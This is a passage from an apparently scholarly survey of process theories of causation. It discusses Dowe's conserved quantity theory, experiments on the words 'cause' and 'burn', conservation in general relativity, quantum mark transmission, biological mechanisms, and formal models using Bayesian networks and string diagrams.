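*The Meaning of Cause and Prevent* (Walsh and Sloman, 2011) reports six experiments on the two kinds of theory. Some of the stories included a mechanism, meaning a continuous process of transmission or exchange from cause to effect. Others had no mechanism, but changing the cause changed the effect. People preferred to use "cause" when there was a mechanism, as a process theorist would expect.

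In *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, Lombrozo (2010) found a different result with double prevention. In one of her stories, Alice wants music and throws a juggling ball at the "on" button of a stereo. While the ball is in the air, Bob starts to pull out the power cord. Carol, who also wants music, stops him by stepping on the cord, and the music starts. Only Alice's action transfers anything to the stereo, but when both women acted deliberately, people tended to agree that each of them had caused the music to start.

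People also accept absences as causes, though not all absences equally. Rose and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Randolph Clarke and others about two drivers who collide at a junction because neither brakes. Greta has a green light and Rachel a red one. People were more willing to call Rachel's failure to brake a cause than Greta's. Yet the collision depended equally on both failures if braking by either driver would have prevented it. So dependence alone does not explain the judgements, and people seem also to consider what each driver ought to have done.

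Rose and colleagues suspected that such results depend a good deal on the word "cause". In English we can say "The sun caused Jane's skin to burn" or "The sun burned Jane's skin". They asked 152 people to read four short stories, including one in which Jane forgets her sunscreen, and to rate statements of both forms from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements were about an absence, such as "The lack of sunscreen burned Jane's skin", and others were about something present, such as the sun.

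In a second study, with 243 people, the experimenters chose the common verbs "turn", "grow", "increase" and "drop" at random. Each person read one story and rated how accurate the statements would be for someone learning English. The experimenters hoped this wording would discourage charitable answers. In a third study, 49 people rated statements about Alice and Carol in the same way. The table gives the mean ratings, averaged over the four stories in the first two studies.

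| What the statement names as the cause | "Caused it to burn" and similar | "Burned it" and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: something present | 5.75 | 5.70 |
| Study 1: an absence | 5.73 | 4.61 |
| Study 2: something present | 5.24 | 4.80 |
| Study 2: an absence | 4.85 | 3.75 |
| Study 3: Alice, who throws the ball | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Study 3: Carol, who steps on the cord | 4.51 | 3.24 |

People thus accept that Carol caused the music to start but tend to deny that she started it. Rose and colleagues conclude that "cause" often expresses dependence, while many verbs with more specific meanings express production. This seems to closely resemble Hall's distinction, and it may explain why experiments that used only the word "cause" so often favoured dependence.

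The evidence is less clear than the averages suggest. With "increase", ratings fell by about a quarter of a point from one wording to the other for both the pump and the lack of a plug, so absences made no special difference. Rose and colleagues also mention that "kill" may allow absences, since we can say that the lack of water killed the plants. They suspect that many of these verbs require the cause to be close to the effect. If so, people may have denied that Carol started the music because her role was indirect, whether or not anything passed from her to the stereo.

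A different kind of process theory might cover absences too. Wolff, Barbey and Hausknecht (2010), in *For Want of a Nail*, propose that an absence causes an effect when the removal of a force leads to it. This fits the trigger case well, because the sear pushes against the hammer until the shooter moves the sear away, but it fits the bomber case badly, because the enemy pilot never exerted a force on Suzy's plane that Billy could remove.

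None of these experiments could refute Dowe or Salmon directly, because neither claims to analyse the everyday concept of causation. Everyday judgements about causes can also be wrong, and physicists do not have to accommodate the mistaken ones. For example, Rose opens another paper with Margaret Mead's note that when a stone falls suddenly in the brush, a Manus adult in Papua New Guinea will usually mutter "a spirit".

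But the experiments do bear on Dowe's claims about our intuitions. He predicts that people will use "cause" for both genuine causation and quasi-causation, because the two are hard to tell apart and equally useful in practice. The ratings for "caused" in the first study agree with this almost exactly. He also thinks that we sense a difference in some cases, and the ratings for "burned" give him some support. They do not show that production alone is genuine causation, because someone who holds that dependence is the general relation, and that burning and breaking are special kinds of it, would expect the same ratings. Dowe has to rely on physics to show that his distinction is more than a feature of certain English verbs.

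## Whether physics supplies what the theory needs, and whether it reaches beyond physics

Dowe can rely on physics only if physicists can define a conserved quantity without using the idea of a cause. A conserved quantity is usually defined as one whose total stays the same in a closed system. Hitchcock objected in 1995 that a closed system is just one that has no causal interactions with anything outside it. If so, Dowe's theory is circular, because he defines causal interactions in terms of conserved quantities, which are defined in terms of closed systems, which are defined in terms of causal interactions.

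### What makes a system closed?

Dowe replied that we can define a closed system using only the quantity concerned. A flask of reacting chemicals, for example, is closed with respect to energy if there is no net flow of energy into or out of it. Schaffer answered that "flow" is what a process theory is supposed to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDaniel suggested that Dowe could list the quantities that matter, such as energy and charge. Alternatively, he could require that a quantity's total in the whole universe stay the same, since there is nothing outside the universe for it to interact with. A list would avoid the circularity, but it would not explain why it includes these quantities but not velocity.

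Choi (2003), in *The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Closed Systems*, points out that a system can be closed with respect to one quantity but not another. Two distant electrons, for example, change each other's momentum but exchange no charge. Physics textbooks usually call a system closed with respect to momentum if no outside force acts on it, but Choi regards force as a causal idea, so Dowe cannot use this definition. Choi also rejects Dowe's appeal to flow. Physicists speak of a flow of energy or charge but never of a flow of speed, and Choi thinks this is because we use the word only for quantities we already take to be conserved.

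His own definition compares two rates of change. Let *Q*ᵢₙ be the amount of a quantity inside a system and *Q*ₒᵤₜ the amount in the rest of the world. The system fails to be closed with respect to *Q* if and only if

d*Q*ᵢₙ/d*t* = −d*Q*ₒᵤₜ/d*t* ≠ 0,

which means that one amount rises exactly as fast as the other falls. In every other case the system is closed. A quantity is conserved if it is a law of nature that any closed system with that quantity keeps the same amount of it.

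Suppose the universe contains only two astronauts, of 60 kg and 120 kg, who push each other apart with a steady force of 60 newtons. Each second, the lighter astronaut gains 60 kg m/s of momentum to the left, and the heavier astronaut, who is the rest of the universe, gains 60 kg m/s to the right. These rates are equal and opposite, so the lighter astronaut is not closed with respect to momentum, and her change in momentum does not break the conservation law. Her velocity changes by 1 m/s each second, but the heavier astronaut's changes by only half as much, so the lighter astronaut counts as closed with respect to velocity. Her velocity still changes, so velocity is not a conserved quantity.

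This definition avoids the circularity because it only involves comparing numbers. But Choi shows that, under it, a conservation law holds if and only if the total in the whole world stays constant. So he ends up with McDaniel's second suggestion, with the added condition that the constancy be a law and not an accident.

Hitchcock renewed his criticism in *Problems for the Conserved Quantity Theory* (2009), which argues that the theory must avoid circularity without making its appeal to conserved quantities redundant, and that it fails to do so. Dowe's treatment of the lit strip of wall shows why redundancy is a worry. He excludes the strip from the causal processes by denying that it is an object, not by denying that it has energy.

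### Energy in a curved space-time

A theory that depends on totals for the whole universe has a problem if the universe has no such totals. Emmy Noether proved early in the twentieth century that conservation laws correspond to symmetries. Energy stays constant if the laws governing a system are the same at all times, and momentum stays constant if they are the same in all places. The space-time of special relativity has both symmetries. But in general relativity, matter curves space-time, so the geometry usually varies with place and time. Physicists can get a constant total for energy only if they can shift the whole geometry in time without altering it. They call a symmetry of this kind a *Killing field*, after the mathematician Wilhelm Killing.

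The oldest light in the universe shows what can happen without one. It has travelled freely for almost 13.8 billion years, and the expansion of space has stretched its wavelength about 1,100 times. Since a photon's energy is inversely proportional to its wavelength, each photon has lost more than 99.9 per cent of its energy, and no other matter or light has gained it. Some physicists conclude that energy is not conserved in an expanding universe. Others say it is conserved if we include the energy of the gravitational field.

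Salmon's best example of a long causal process was a photon crossing intergalactic space. As measured from the galaxies it passes, the photon loses energy all the way without interacting with anything, so it does not keep the fixed amount of energy he required. Dowe allows the amount to vary, so his only difficulty is whether energy still counts as a conserved quantity.

Alexander Rueger argued in 1998 that in some of the space-times that general relativity permits, nobody can formulate a global conservation law, so Dowe's theory implies that they contain no causal processes. Dowe replied that, as far as we know, our space-time is not one of them, because it has the right symmetry and global conservation laws hold in it. This would be a good reply if it were true, since Dowe claims only to describe causation in the actual world.

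It is not true as he stated it. Curiel (2000), in *The Constraints General Relativity Places on Physicalist Accounts of Causality*, argues that general relativity does not permit the rigorous conservation principles that transfer theories need, so these theories cannot be fundamental. He notes that a single speck of dust in an otherwise symmetrical space-time is enough to rule out a Killing field. Even if we smooth out all the dust and galaxies, the universe is expanding, so its geometry changes over time.

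Electric charge doesn't have this problem. To find the total momentum of several bodies, we have to add quantities that have directions, and in a curved space-time there is generally no unique way to compare directions at distant places. Charge has no direction, so we only add numbers, and the total stays constant without a Killing field. An electron is therefore a causal process on Dowe's theory no matter how space-time curves. But charge doesn't help much with interactions, because two colliding billiard balls exchange momentum and energy and need not exchange any charge.

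Murgueitio Ramírez, Read and Páez, in *Causation and the conservation of energy in general relativity*, offer Dowe a better defence. They agree that what he said was insufficient but argue that approximate symmetries are enough. They rely on work by the physicist Abraham Harte, who showed in 2008 how to construct something very like a Killing field around any observer's world line, even close to a black hole. The symmetry is exact along the line and approximate nearby. It yields quantities that are conserved or that change very slowly, and they propose counting an exchange of either kind of quantity as a causal interaction.

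For everyday causes, the approximation is extremely good. Even if the space in a room expanded at the same rate as the universe, a pulse of light crossing ten metres would lose less than one part in 10²⁵ of its energy. Murgueitio Ramírez and colleagues argue that an exchange of an almost-conserved quantity is simply causal, not "almost causal", in reply to the objection that if conservation is a matter of degree, causation must be too. They add that the theory still excludes shadows, because the almost-conserved quantities belong to the same things as the exactly conserved ones, such as particles and planets. They seem right about shadows, but they don't say how slowly a quantity must change to count as almost conserved.

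Physicists also often treat a star or a black hole as if it were alone in a space-time that becomes flat far away. Such a space-time does have a constant total energy. Patrick Duerr objects that our universe is not like this, even approximately, so we should not assume that the energy in the model is real. Murgueitio Ramírez and colleagues reply that physicists use the same idealisation when they test general relativity, and that doubting everything derived from it would mean doubting that theory. But they concede that the energy belongs to the black hole together with a large region of space around it, so on Dowe's theory the causal object is not the black hole by itself.

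A third defence uses a law that holds at each point of space-time and balances the energy of matter against that of the gravitational field. There are infinitely many expressions for the gravitational part, though, and their values depend on the coordinates we use. Vincent Lam objected that we can always choose coordinates in which the gravitational energy at a given point is zero, so whether an interaction is causal would depend on our choice. But the kinetic energy of a billiard ball is also zero for an observer moving with it, and Dowe allows an object to possess a zero amount.

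The choice of expression may matter less than it seems. Jupiter's gravity squeezes and stretches its moon Io, which heats the moon's interior. Marc Favata showed in 2001 that three well-known expressions for gravitational energy, which give different values for the energy in the field, all give the same value for the work Jupiter does on Io. That work is the energy that passes to the moon, and Dowe's definition of an interaction requires only the exchange.

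Two stars that orbit each other are a harder case. Physicists say the stars cause gravitational waves, and they normally calculate the waves' energy far from the source. Dowe's definition requires an exchange where the world lines of the stars and the waves meet, but it is unclear whether there is a well-defined wave so close to the stars. Murgueitio Ramírez and colleagues leave this case open. They note that rival theories also have trouble with general relativity. It seems that an asteroid would have moved differently if the Earth had been elsewhere, so a counterfactual theorist may say the Earth caused its acceleration. In general relativity, however, the asteroid is in free fall and follows the path that any undisturbed object would follow.

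Kistler concludes more modestly that causation may consist in transfer wherever space-time is approximately flat. This covers breaking windows and colliding billiard balls, but not claims about how the Big Bang caused the large-scale state of the universe today.

### Quantities made to order

In *Causation as Folk Science*, Norton approves of Dowe and Salmon's decision to leave the list of conserved quantities open, but warns that if we are too permissive about what counts as one, we can invent "artificial conserved quantities specially tailored" to make any process causal.

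It is easy to invent a conserved quantity for shadows. Suppose every shadow has one unit of "shade", and every object has minus one unit for each shadow it casts. When the sun comes out, a tree goes from zero to minus one and its new shadow has plus one. The world's total is always zero, so shade is conserved, and every shadow possesses it. Salmon's requirement of a natural zero, which he used against the charge-plus-seventeen example, does not exclude shade, because an object has zero shade when it casts no shadow.

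One reply is that the total stays at zero by definition. No experiment could have shown otherwise, whereas physicists had to discover that charge is conserved and that parity is not. Choi requires the constancy to be a law of nature, which could exclude shade for this reason. Another reply is that shade jumps between the tree and its shadow, which may be twenty metres apart, with nothing passing between them to keep the total at zero. When a photon turns into an electron and a positron, by contrast, the two charges appear in the same place.

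Relativity gives us a reason to require this local balance. If a charge vanished on Earth and an equal one appeared on the Moon at the same moment, observers moving at different speeds would disagree about which event came first, and some would find that the total had changed between the two events. Choi's definition compares only the totals inside and outside a system, so adding a requirement that nothing jump from one place to another would strengthen it.

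These replies exclude shade, but only by leaving the choice of quantities to physicists. Norton (2024), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, raises a dilemma for anyone who does this. A theory of causation either restricts what scientists may find or it doesn't. Philosophers who tried to impose restrictions have a poor record. For example, they insisted that nothing acts at a distance, which conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity, and later that earlier events fully determine every event, which conflicted with quantum mechanics. But if the theory imposes no restriction, it merely attaches the label "causal" to connections that scientists have already found. Norton compares this to the way florists divide plants into flowers and weeds.

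Dowe's theory seems to belong on the second side of the dilemma, since he accepts whatever conservation laws physicists discover. Norton favours labelling as causes the things we can use to manipulate the world, and he allows that a label can be useful if it follows a real distinction. By that standard Dowe's label is useful too, because the difference between a pulse of light and a moving spot is real and physicists need it to state the speed limit correctly. But Dowe cannot claim that physicists learn anything new about the pulse from his theory.

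### Marking a quantum system

Stergiou asks whether quantum theory contains continuous causal processes of the kind Salmon hoped would answer Hume. He uses Salmon's original idea of a mark and an abstract form of quantum theory in which an algebra represents everything we could measure on a system.

In this setting a process is a system together with a rule for how its measurable quantities change over time. We mark the process by measuring the system and keeping it whatever the result. The mark is present at a later time if the measurement has changed the expected average result for some chosen quantity at that time. The process transmits the mark continuously if the change is present at every later moment in some interval.

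An electron in a magnetic field illustrates the definitions. Its spin initially points east, and the field turns it steadily in the horizontal plane. If we leave the electron alone and then test whether its spin points east, the result is certain to be "yes" at the start, has a 50 per cent chance of being "yes" after a quarter turn, and is certain to be "no" after half a turn. Now suppose somebody measures at the start whether the spin points north or south, without recording the result. This disturbs the spin so that the chance of "east" is 50 per cent at all later times. The mark therefore shows at almost every moment, but it disappears for an instant after a quarter turn and again after three quarters, when the marked and unmarked electrons both have a 50 per cent chance.

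Stergiou proves two results about marks made in this way. First, a mark that appears at some later stage also appears at infinitely many stages in between. Second, in some processes that meet a precise smoothness condition, the mark appears at every stage except isolated points. He calls these processes "gappy" and describes his work as preliminary, since he thinks causal processes should transmit influence without gaps. The second result fits less well with quantum field theory, where it requires marks that are only approximately confined to one place.

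Salmon's "at-at" theory does not allow such gaps. Dowe could accept them, since he allows an object to exist discontinuously. The electron's gap, though, seems to come from our choice of test. After a quarter turn, the spin of the unmarked electron points due north or due south, depending on the direction of the field, and a test along that line would reveal the mark at once. So a gap in one measurable quantity does not show that the influence has gone.

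Pairs of entangled particles are a more familiar problem. Physicists can prepare two electrons so that measuring their spins along the same direction always gives opposite results, even when the measurements are too close together in time for light to travel between them. Nothing that carries energy links the measurements, so a transfer theory implies that neither causes the other. Kistler accepts this and supports it by pointing out that nobody can control one result by interfering with the other particle.

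### Which end is the cause?

Dowe explains the same correlations by backward causation, in which a measurement on one particle affects the pair's state at the earlier time when the particles separated. He therefore needs something other than time order to determine which event is the cause. His two definitions do not determine this, so he uses open forks.

Salmon wrote in 1997 that he had never meant his definitions to supply a direction. He suggested three other sources for it. One was the conjunctive fork, as in the spoiled dinner case. The others were the increase of entropy, which is why milk stirred into coffee does not separate again, and the decay of neutral K-mesons, short-lived particles whose behaviour is not quite the same forwards and backwards in time. He thought he and Dowe no longer disagreed about this.

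A collision between two billiard balls has few of these features. It need not produce a suitable fork, it involves no K-mesons, and if the balls are perfectly elastic it produces no entropy. A film of it looks just as natural run backwards. For such cases, Dowe falls back on the direction of most causation in the world. But then whether the first ball's motion caused the second's, or the reverse, depends on what happens elsewhere, so causation is again less local than process theories seemed to make it.

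Kistler accepts that if the laws governing energy transfer work equally well in both directions, the direction of causation must come from something else, such as the many irreversible processes in our part of the universe that all run the same way. He describes two fuller accounts. David Albert traces the direction to the universe's very low entropy in the distant past. Huw Price and Jenann Ismael hold that we project it onto the world because we are agents who deliberate about what to do next. Dowe cannot adopt the second account, because he thinks the quantum measurement really acts backwards, against the direction in which agents plan.

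Another option is to build a direction into the transfer. *Anchoring causal connections in physical concepts* (2014) discusses Andreas Bartels and Daniel Wohlfarth's proposal that two events in general relativity are causally connected if and only if energy flows from one to the other in a way that is not symmetrical in time. The paper criticizes them for not saying which notion of causation they have in mind.

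Dowe's own account does at least lead to a prediction. If a measurement affects the earlier state of the particles, there should be a fork that opens towards the past. Some other event before the measurement should be correlated with the particles' state, and only the later measurement should screen off that correlation. Hausman replies that nobody could test this. If we could observe the other event first, we could change our minds about the measurement and destroy the correlation. So the event must be one we cannot discover until it is too late to interfere. Hausman thinks that to call something a cause is to say what would happen if we manipulated it, and that a claim about causes is empty if we cannot even conceive of a test. This objection counts heavily against Dowe's backward causes, but much less against using forks to find the direction of ordinary causes.

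### Prices and requests

Even with a direction for causation, the theory is stated in terms of energy, momentum and charge, and people describe most of the causes they care about in other terms. A rise in interest rates slows house-building, but economists have no conserved quantity to trace from one to the other. Money is not conserved, because banks create it when they lend and it disappears when borrowers repay.

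A reductionist replies that economics does not need its own conservation law. A rise in interest rates consists of meetings, emails and changes to computer records, and physical causal processes lead from these to the builder who cancels an order for bricks. Dowe takes this view, holding that underlying physical causation makes everyday causal claims true, so the everyday facts could not differ unless the physical facts did too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this commits him to a fairly thorough reductionism, and that everyday causal claims are hard to translate into physical ones even in the case of chalk on a billiard ball.

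The reductionist is probably right that the physical processes are there, but they explain very little. Suppose Mary asks Peter to stand up, and he does. The sound of her voice carries perhaps a hundred-thousandth of a joule, while Peter needs about 200 joules to lift his body out of the chair, all of which his muscles supply. He would also have stood up if Mary had written him a note, which would have reached him by light instead of sound. He would have stayed in his seat if she had spoken just as loudly about the weather.

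Kistler uses this example to argue that an ordinary causal claim needs two things to make it true. There must be a physical process between the particular events, and the relevant features of the cause must make a difference to the relevant features of the effect. Mary's voice reaches Peter's ear by a physical process, and the meaning of her words makes the difference.

This also helps with Jaegwon Kim's argument that the mind cannot affect the body. Kim assumes that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause at each earlier time, and that nothing distinct from that cause can also cause the event. It follows that Peter's decision to stand has no effect if it is anything more than the state of his brain. A process theorist may seem bound to agree, since only physical things have energy to exchange.

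But Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets of every shade and at nothing else. When it pecks at a scarlet target, the target's being scarlet guarantees that it is red. Yet "it pecked because the target is red" is the more informative explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Likewise, Peter would have stood up even if his decision had taken a slightly different form in his brain. The decision can be a cause alongside the brain state if causes are what make a difference, but Kim's argument is much harder to resist if causes are only what exchange energy.

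### One relation or many?

Nancy Cartwright draws a more radical conclusion from cases in economics. She rejects the conserved quantity theory and its main rivals because each tries to describe a single relation. She thinks there are many kinds of causal law, which work in different ways and have their own characteristic signs, and that "there are no interesting features that they all share in common". Hausman ends his review of Dowe's book with a similar suspicion. He suggests that facts about processes may be necessary for the truth of some causal beliefs and sufficient for others, without there being any one relation called causation.

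If pluralism is true, Dowe does not have to explain causation in the housing market by conserved quantities. But pluralism makes it puzzling that different kinds of evidence so often bear on the same claim. Doctors believe that smoking causes cancer partly because smokers get cancer more often and partly because chemists can trace how substances in smoke damage DNA. If "cause" meant one thing in the statistics and another in the laboratory, these findings would support two different claims. Kistler denies that the word is ambiguous in this way, and he seems right. The chemistry makes doctors more confident that the statistical link is not misleading, which is hard to explain unless both are evidence for the same claim.

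Many philosophers of biology have instead kept Salmon's interest in how causes work but dropped his appeal to conserved quantities. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that biologists explain things by describing *mechanisms*, which consist of parts and their activities, organised so that they regularly produce some result. They allowed that some interactions in physics might consist only of exchanges of conserved quantities, but thought this left out most of what other scientists know about how things bring about changes. A protein and a strand of DNA do exchange momentum, but knowing this is almost no use to a biologist, who wants to know that the protein binds to the DNA and what it blocks when it does.

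The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, makes the enzymes for digesting lactose mainly when lactose is available. At other times, a protein called a repressor sits on the DNA and keeps the cell from reading the genes for these enzymes. When lactose enters the cell, a sugar made from it attaches to the repressor, which then releases the DNA. The sugar supplies none of the energy for reading the genes, so by Dowe's standards it only quasi-causes the cell to make the enzymes. A mechanist would count the repressor's removal as a step in the mechanism.

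Stuart Glennan turned this approach into a theory of causation. Kistler reports that Glennan holds two events to be causally related if and only if a mechanism connects them, and defines a mechanism as a system whose parts interact "according to direct causal laws". This definition uses the word "causal", so it does not explain causation in other terms. Glennan answers that we can usually explain an interaction between parts by a further mechanism at a lower level. For example, long-term memory depends on changes in the connections between nerve cells, which depend in turn on molecules inside the cells.

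Explaining interactions by their smaller parts cannot go on for ever, because the most basic interactions have none. Glennan relies on laws of nature at that point, while Woodward would say that changing one thing changes another. Kistler suggests that the basic interactions might be transfers of conserved quantities. In that case a biologist could explain how lactose switches on a gene without mentioning momentum, even though each step would ultimately depend on molecules exchanging it.

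## Formal models of processes: Bayesian networks and string diagrams

A biologist who knows how lactose switches on a gene may still want to know how much more likely a cell is to make the enzymes if she adds lactose. To calculate this, she needs a list of the variables, a record of which depend directly on which, some numbers, and a rule for working out what happens when she changes one variable. Judea Pearl, and separately Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, developed these tools in the late twentieth century for theories that treat causation as a relation between events, while process theorists had almost none of them.

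In *Modeling Causal Processes*, Otsuka, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) explain the gap using Glymour's 2004 contrast between two styles of philosophy. Socratic philosophers ask what causation is and test proposed definitions against counterexamples. Euclidean philosophers set out rules for reasoning about causes, much as Euclid did for points and lines, and worry little about what causation consists of. The long dispute over shadows is Socratic. Otsuka and colleagues know of no earlier Euclidean work on processes, though Stergiou's quantum version of the mark theory comes close. Stergiou also defined processes and marks for classical systems, but the kind of measurement he used for marking never leaves a mark on a classical system, so his results do not apply to billiard balls.

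### Seeing and making

A *Bayesian network* has a set of variables, an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes, and a table of probabilities for each variable given those causes. The spoiled dinner needs three variables, for the food, Smith's health and Jones's health, with an arrow from the food to each student. As before, the food is bad one night in ten and makes each student ill with probability 0.8, against 0.05 for good food. The probability of any combination is then

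P(food, Smith, Jones) = P(food) × P(Smith | food) × P(Jones | food).

If you find Smith ill, the probability that the food was bad rises from 10 to 64 per cent, and the probability that Jones is ill rises from 12.5 to 53 per cent. If you instead make Smith ill by slipping something into his tea, his illness is no evidence about the food, so the probability that Jones is ill stays at 12.5 per cent. The rule for such an *intervention* is to delete the arrows that lead into the variable, set the variable to the chosen value and leave every other table unchanged.

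A *structural causal model* uses equations instead of the tables. Lorenz and Tull (2023) explain in *Causal models in string diagrams* that it assumes everything has determining causes and that probabilities reflect the ones we have left out. For example, we might write that Smith is ill if the food is bad and he is not resistant to it, or if he has a virus. If we know that he ate bad food, fell ill and had no virus, we can work out that he would have been well if the food had been good. The tables of a Bayesian network do not determine the answers to questions like this about a particular night.

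We can sometimes predict the result of an intervention that nobody has carried out. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, work through an invented example in which 68 per cent of smokers and 19 per cent of non-smokers get cancer. A tobacco company suggests that some hidden factor, such as a gene, makes people both smoke and get cancer. Suppose, however, that smoking affects cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that the hidden factor does not itself affect tar. We can then find the effect of tar by comparing smokers who have it with smokers who don't, doing the same for non-smokers, and averaging the results according to how common each group is. This gives a 75.6 per cent chance of cancer with tar and 22.8 per cent without. Since 59.5 per cent of smokers have tar, making everybody smoke would give a cancer rate of

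0.595 × 0.756 + 0.405 × 0.228 ≈ 0.54.

The same calculation for a population of non-smokers gives 0.25. So smoking roughly doubles the risk in this example, and the hidden factor accounts for the rest of the difference. A process theorist should find this encouraging, because the calculation depends on knowing about a step between cause and effect.

### Arrows and possible processes

In structural causal models, whether one event counts as the cause of another can depend on which variables we include, and modellers admit that they have no complete method for choosing them. Handfield and colleagues try to repair this weakness with processes.

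Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at the bottle and Suzy's gets there first. The simplest model has three variables and one interesting equation:

bottle breaks = Suzy throws *or* Billy throws.

The breaking doesn't depend on either throw alone, so Hitchcock allowed modellers to vary other events in certain ways before checking for dependence. We may suppose that Billy doesn't throw, because this wouldn't affect Suzy's throw or the breaking. The breaking then depends on Suzy's throw, which makes her throw a cause. But the same reasoning with the names swapped makes Billy's throw a cause as well.

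Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, favour a more detailed model, with extra variables for whether each stone hits and an equation by which Billy's stone hits only if Suzy's does not. This model gives the right answer, but we also need a rule for when to add such variables. They say that to argue that one event rather than another was the cause, we need a variable whose value depends on which of them was the cause. Handfield and colleagues object that we cannot apply this rule until we know which event was the cause. Halpern and Pearl also define an "active causal process", but only as a smallest suitable set of variables within the model, so we cannot use it to check whether we chose the right variables. Gallow instead offers a theory in which we never have to withdraw a causal claim when we add variables.

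Handfield and colleagues require every arrow to correspond to a possible physical process. In at least one situation that the equations allow, a process must be able to connect an event that settles the value of the first variable with an event that settles the value of the second. The flight of a stone does this for each child's throw. For an omission, they use an event that rules out the omitted act. If Suzy fails to catch a ball and it breaks a window, there is no event of her not catching it, but the ball's flight past her rules out a catch, and a process runs from there to the window. A single arrow from Billy's shot at the enemy pilot to Suzy's bombing raid breaks the rule because no process could connect them, so the model must include the enemy's attack as an intermediate variable.

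This rule alone does not exclude Billy's throw as a cause, since his stone could have broken the bottle. Handfield and colleagues therefore also consider what is possible once Suzy has thrown. Her stone will get there first, so no process can physically run from Billy's throw to the breaking of the bottle. They call Billy's arrow "wounded" and remove it. His throw no longer appears in the equation for the bottle and cannot be a cause. Suzy's arrow remains, because Billy's throw does nothing to stop her stone.

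They do not say what the new equation should be. The obvious choice is "bottle breaks = Suzy throws", which makes her throw a cause. But it implies that the bottle would have survived if she hadn't thrown, which is false, because Billy's stone would have hit it. So we could use the reduced model to find out what broke the bottle, but we would need the original to work out what would have happened otherwise.

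The other gap concerns which processes count. Light also travels from Billy's throw to the bottle, so Handfield and colleagues require the process to be *salient*, and they accept that salience is partly psychological. This helps them with a case in which Suzy catches a ball that would otherwise have hit a brick wall in front of a window, and people are unsure whether she saved the window. If they think of the ball flying past her and into the glass, the wall makes that process impossible and her arrow is removed. If they think of the ball coming to rest in her hand, the arrow stays. This explains the hesitation well, but Salmon wanted causation to be an objective feature of the world. Handfield and colleagues leave open whether salience belongs to causation itself or only to our judgements about it. They also admit that we may find some processes salient because of what we already believe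 about causes, for instance that balls can break windows and light cannot.

### Wires and boxes

Handfield and colleagues recommend using processes to determine which arrows we may draw in a Bayesian network, but the processes themselves do not appear in the network. Otsuka and colleagues represent processes directly in *string diagrams*, which come from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things fit together in sequence and side by side.

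A wire represents a process and a box represents an interaction. A collision between two balls is a box with two wires entering and two leaving, and radioactive decay is a box with one entering and several leaving. A box may also have one wire in and one out. For instance, when a factory machine stamps a ball, the ball and machine interact, but a diagram concerned only with the balls can omit the machine. A triangle marks where a process enters the diagram when we don't care about its origin. Unlike a world line, which is the path of one particular object, a wire stands for a *type* of process, so the wire for a ball covers many possible throws.

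Two boxes can be joined in sequence, with the output of one feeding the other, or placed side by side. The result is another box, and the order in which we make the joins does not affect it. We can therefore treat a plant as a single box that takes in sunlight, water and carbon dioxide and gives out oxygen, water and glucose. We can also treat it as two smaller boxes joined together. The first uses sunlight and water to make oxygen and ATP, a molecule that stores energy, and the second uses ATP and carbon dioxide to make glucose and water. A biochemist could divide each of these further. Salmon distinguished explaining an event by what led up to it from explaining it by the mechanisms that make it up, and the diagrams can represent both.

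To get numbers, Otsuka and colleagues use a *functor*, a mapping that preserves the way things fit together. It assigns a set of possible values to each wire and a *stochastic matrix* to each box. This is a table of probabilities for the outputs given the inputs, in which the probabilities for each input add up to one. Joining boxes in sequence corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Here is their invented table for the first stage of photosynthesis, turned on its side:

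| Sunlight and water | Plenty of oxygen and ATP | Plenty of oxygen only | Plenty of ATP only | Little of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both plentiful | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only sunlight plentiful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Only water plentiful | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Both scarce | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Sunlight is plentiful with probability 0.6 and water with probability 0.5, independently. The four rows therefore have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The probability of plenty of both oxygen and ATP is

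0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.29.

The other three columns give 0.12, 0.11 and 0.48. (The preprint has 0.28, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.50, because its authors swapped the probabilities of the two middle rows.)

An intervention replaces part of the diagram. If a scientist waters the plant, we replace the triangle for water with one in which water is certain to be plentiful. The probability of plenty of ATP then rises from 0.40 to 0.50. According to the table for the second stage, if carbon dioxide is plentiful, the probability of plenty of glucose is 0.9 with plenty of ATP and 0.3 without it. So watering raises the probability of plenty of glucose from 0.54 to 0.60.

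### Testing for relevance

Otsuka and colleagues use interventions to answer the objection that a network of processes includes irrelevant factors, such as the birth control pills that John Jones takes. Their diagram has one box with two input wires, for the pills and for the body of the person who takes them, and one output wire, for whether that person becomes pregnant.

They don't give figures, but suppose the probability of pregnancy over a year is 0.85 for a woman who takes no pills and 0.05 for a woman who takes them. For a man it is zero either way. If we set the body to "male" and intervene on the pills, the probability of pregnancy stays at zero, so the pills are irrelevant for Jones. If we set the body to "female", the same intervention changes the probability by 0.80, so they are relevant for his wife. In general, a process is irrelevant to an outcome, given the state of the other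 processes, if no intervention on it would change the probabilities of the outcome.

This gives the right answer, and the doctor in Jones's case could use it. But the wires and the box are the same for Jones and his wife, and the answer comes from the numbers in the table. Otsuka and colleagues say that their method handles irrelevance the same way a Bayesian network does. They show that process theorists can use Woodward's test, but not that processes make it unnecessary.

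The test also needs adjusting to handle the blue spot on the cue ball. Otsuka and colleagues define relevance for a whole process, and the cue ball is relevant to where the eight ball goes, but the question was which of its *features* mattered. We can answer it by giving the ball's wire four values, one for each combination of fast or slow and spotted or clean. Changing "fast and spotted" to "fast and clean" makes no difference to the eight ball, while changing it to "slow and spotted" does.

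The case of the two stones is more awkward. In the diagram, the bottle is a box with two input wires, one for each stone. If Billy throws, no intervention on Suzy's throw would change the probability that the bottle ends up broken, so her stone is irrelevant by this test. Process theorists were proud of getting this case right, but by adopting the test they have taken on the main problem of counterfactual theories.

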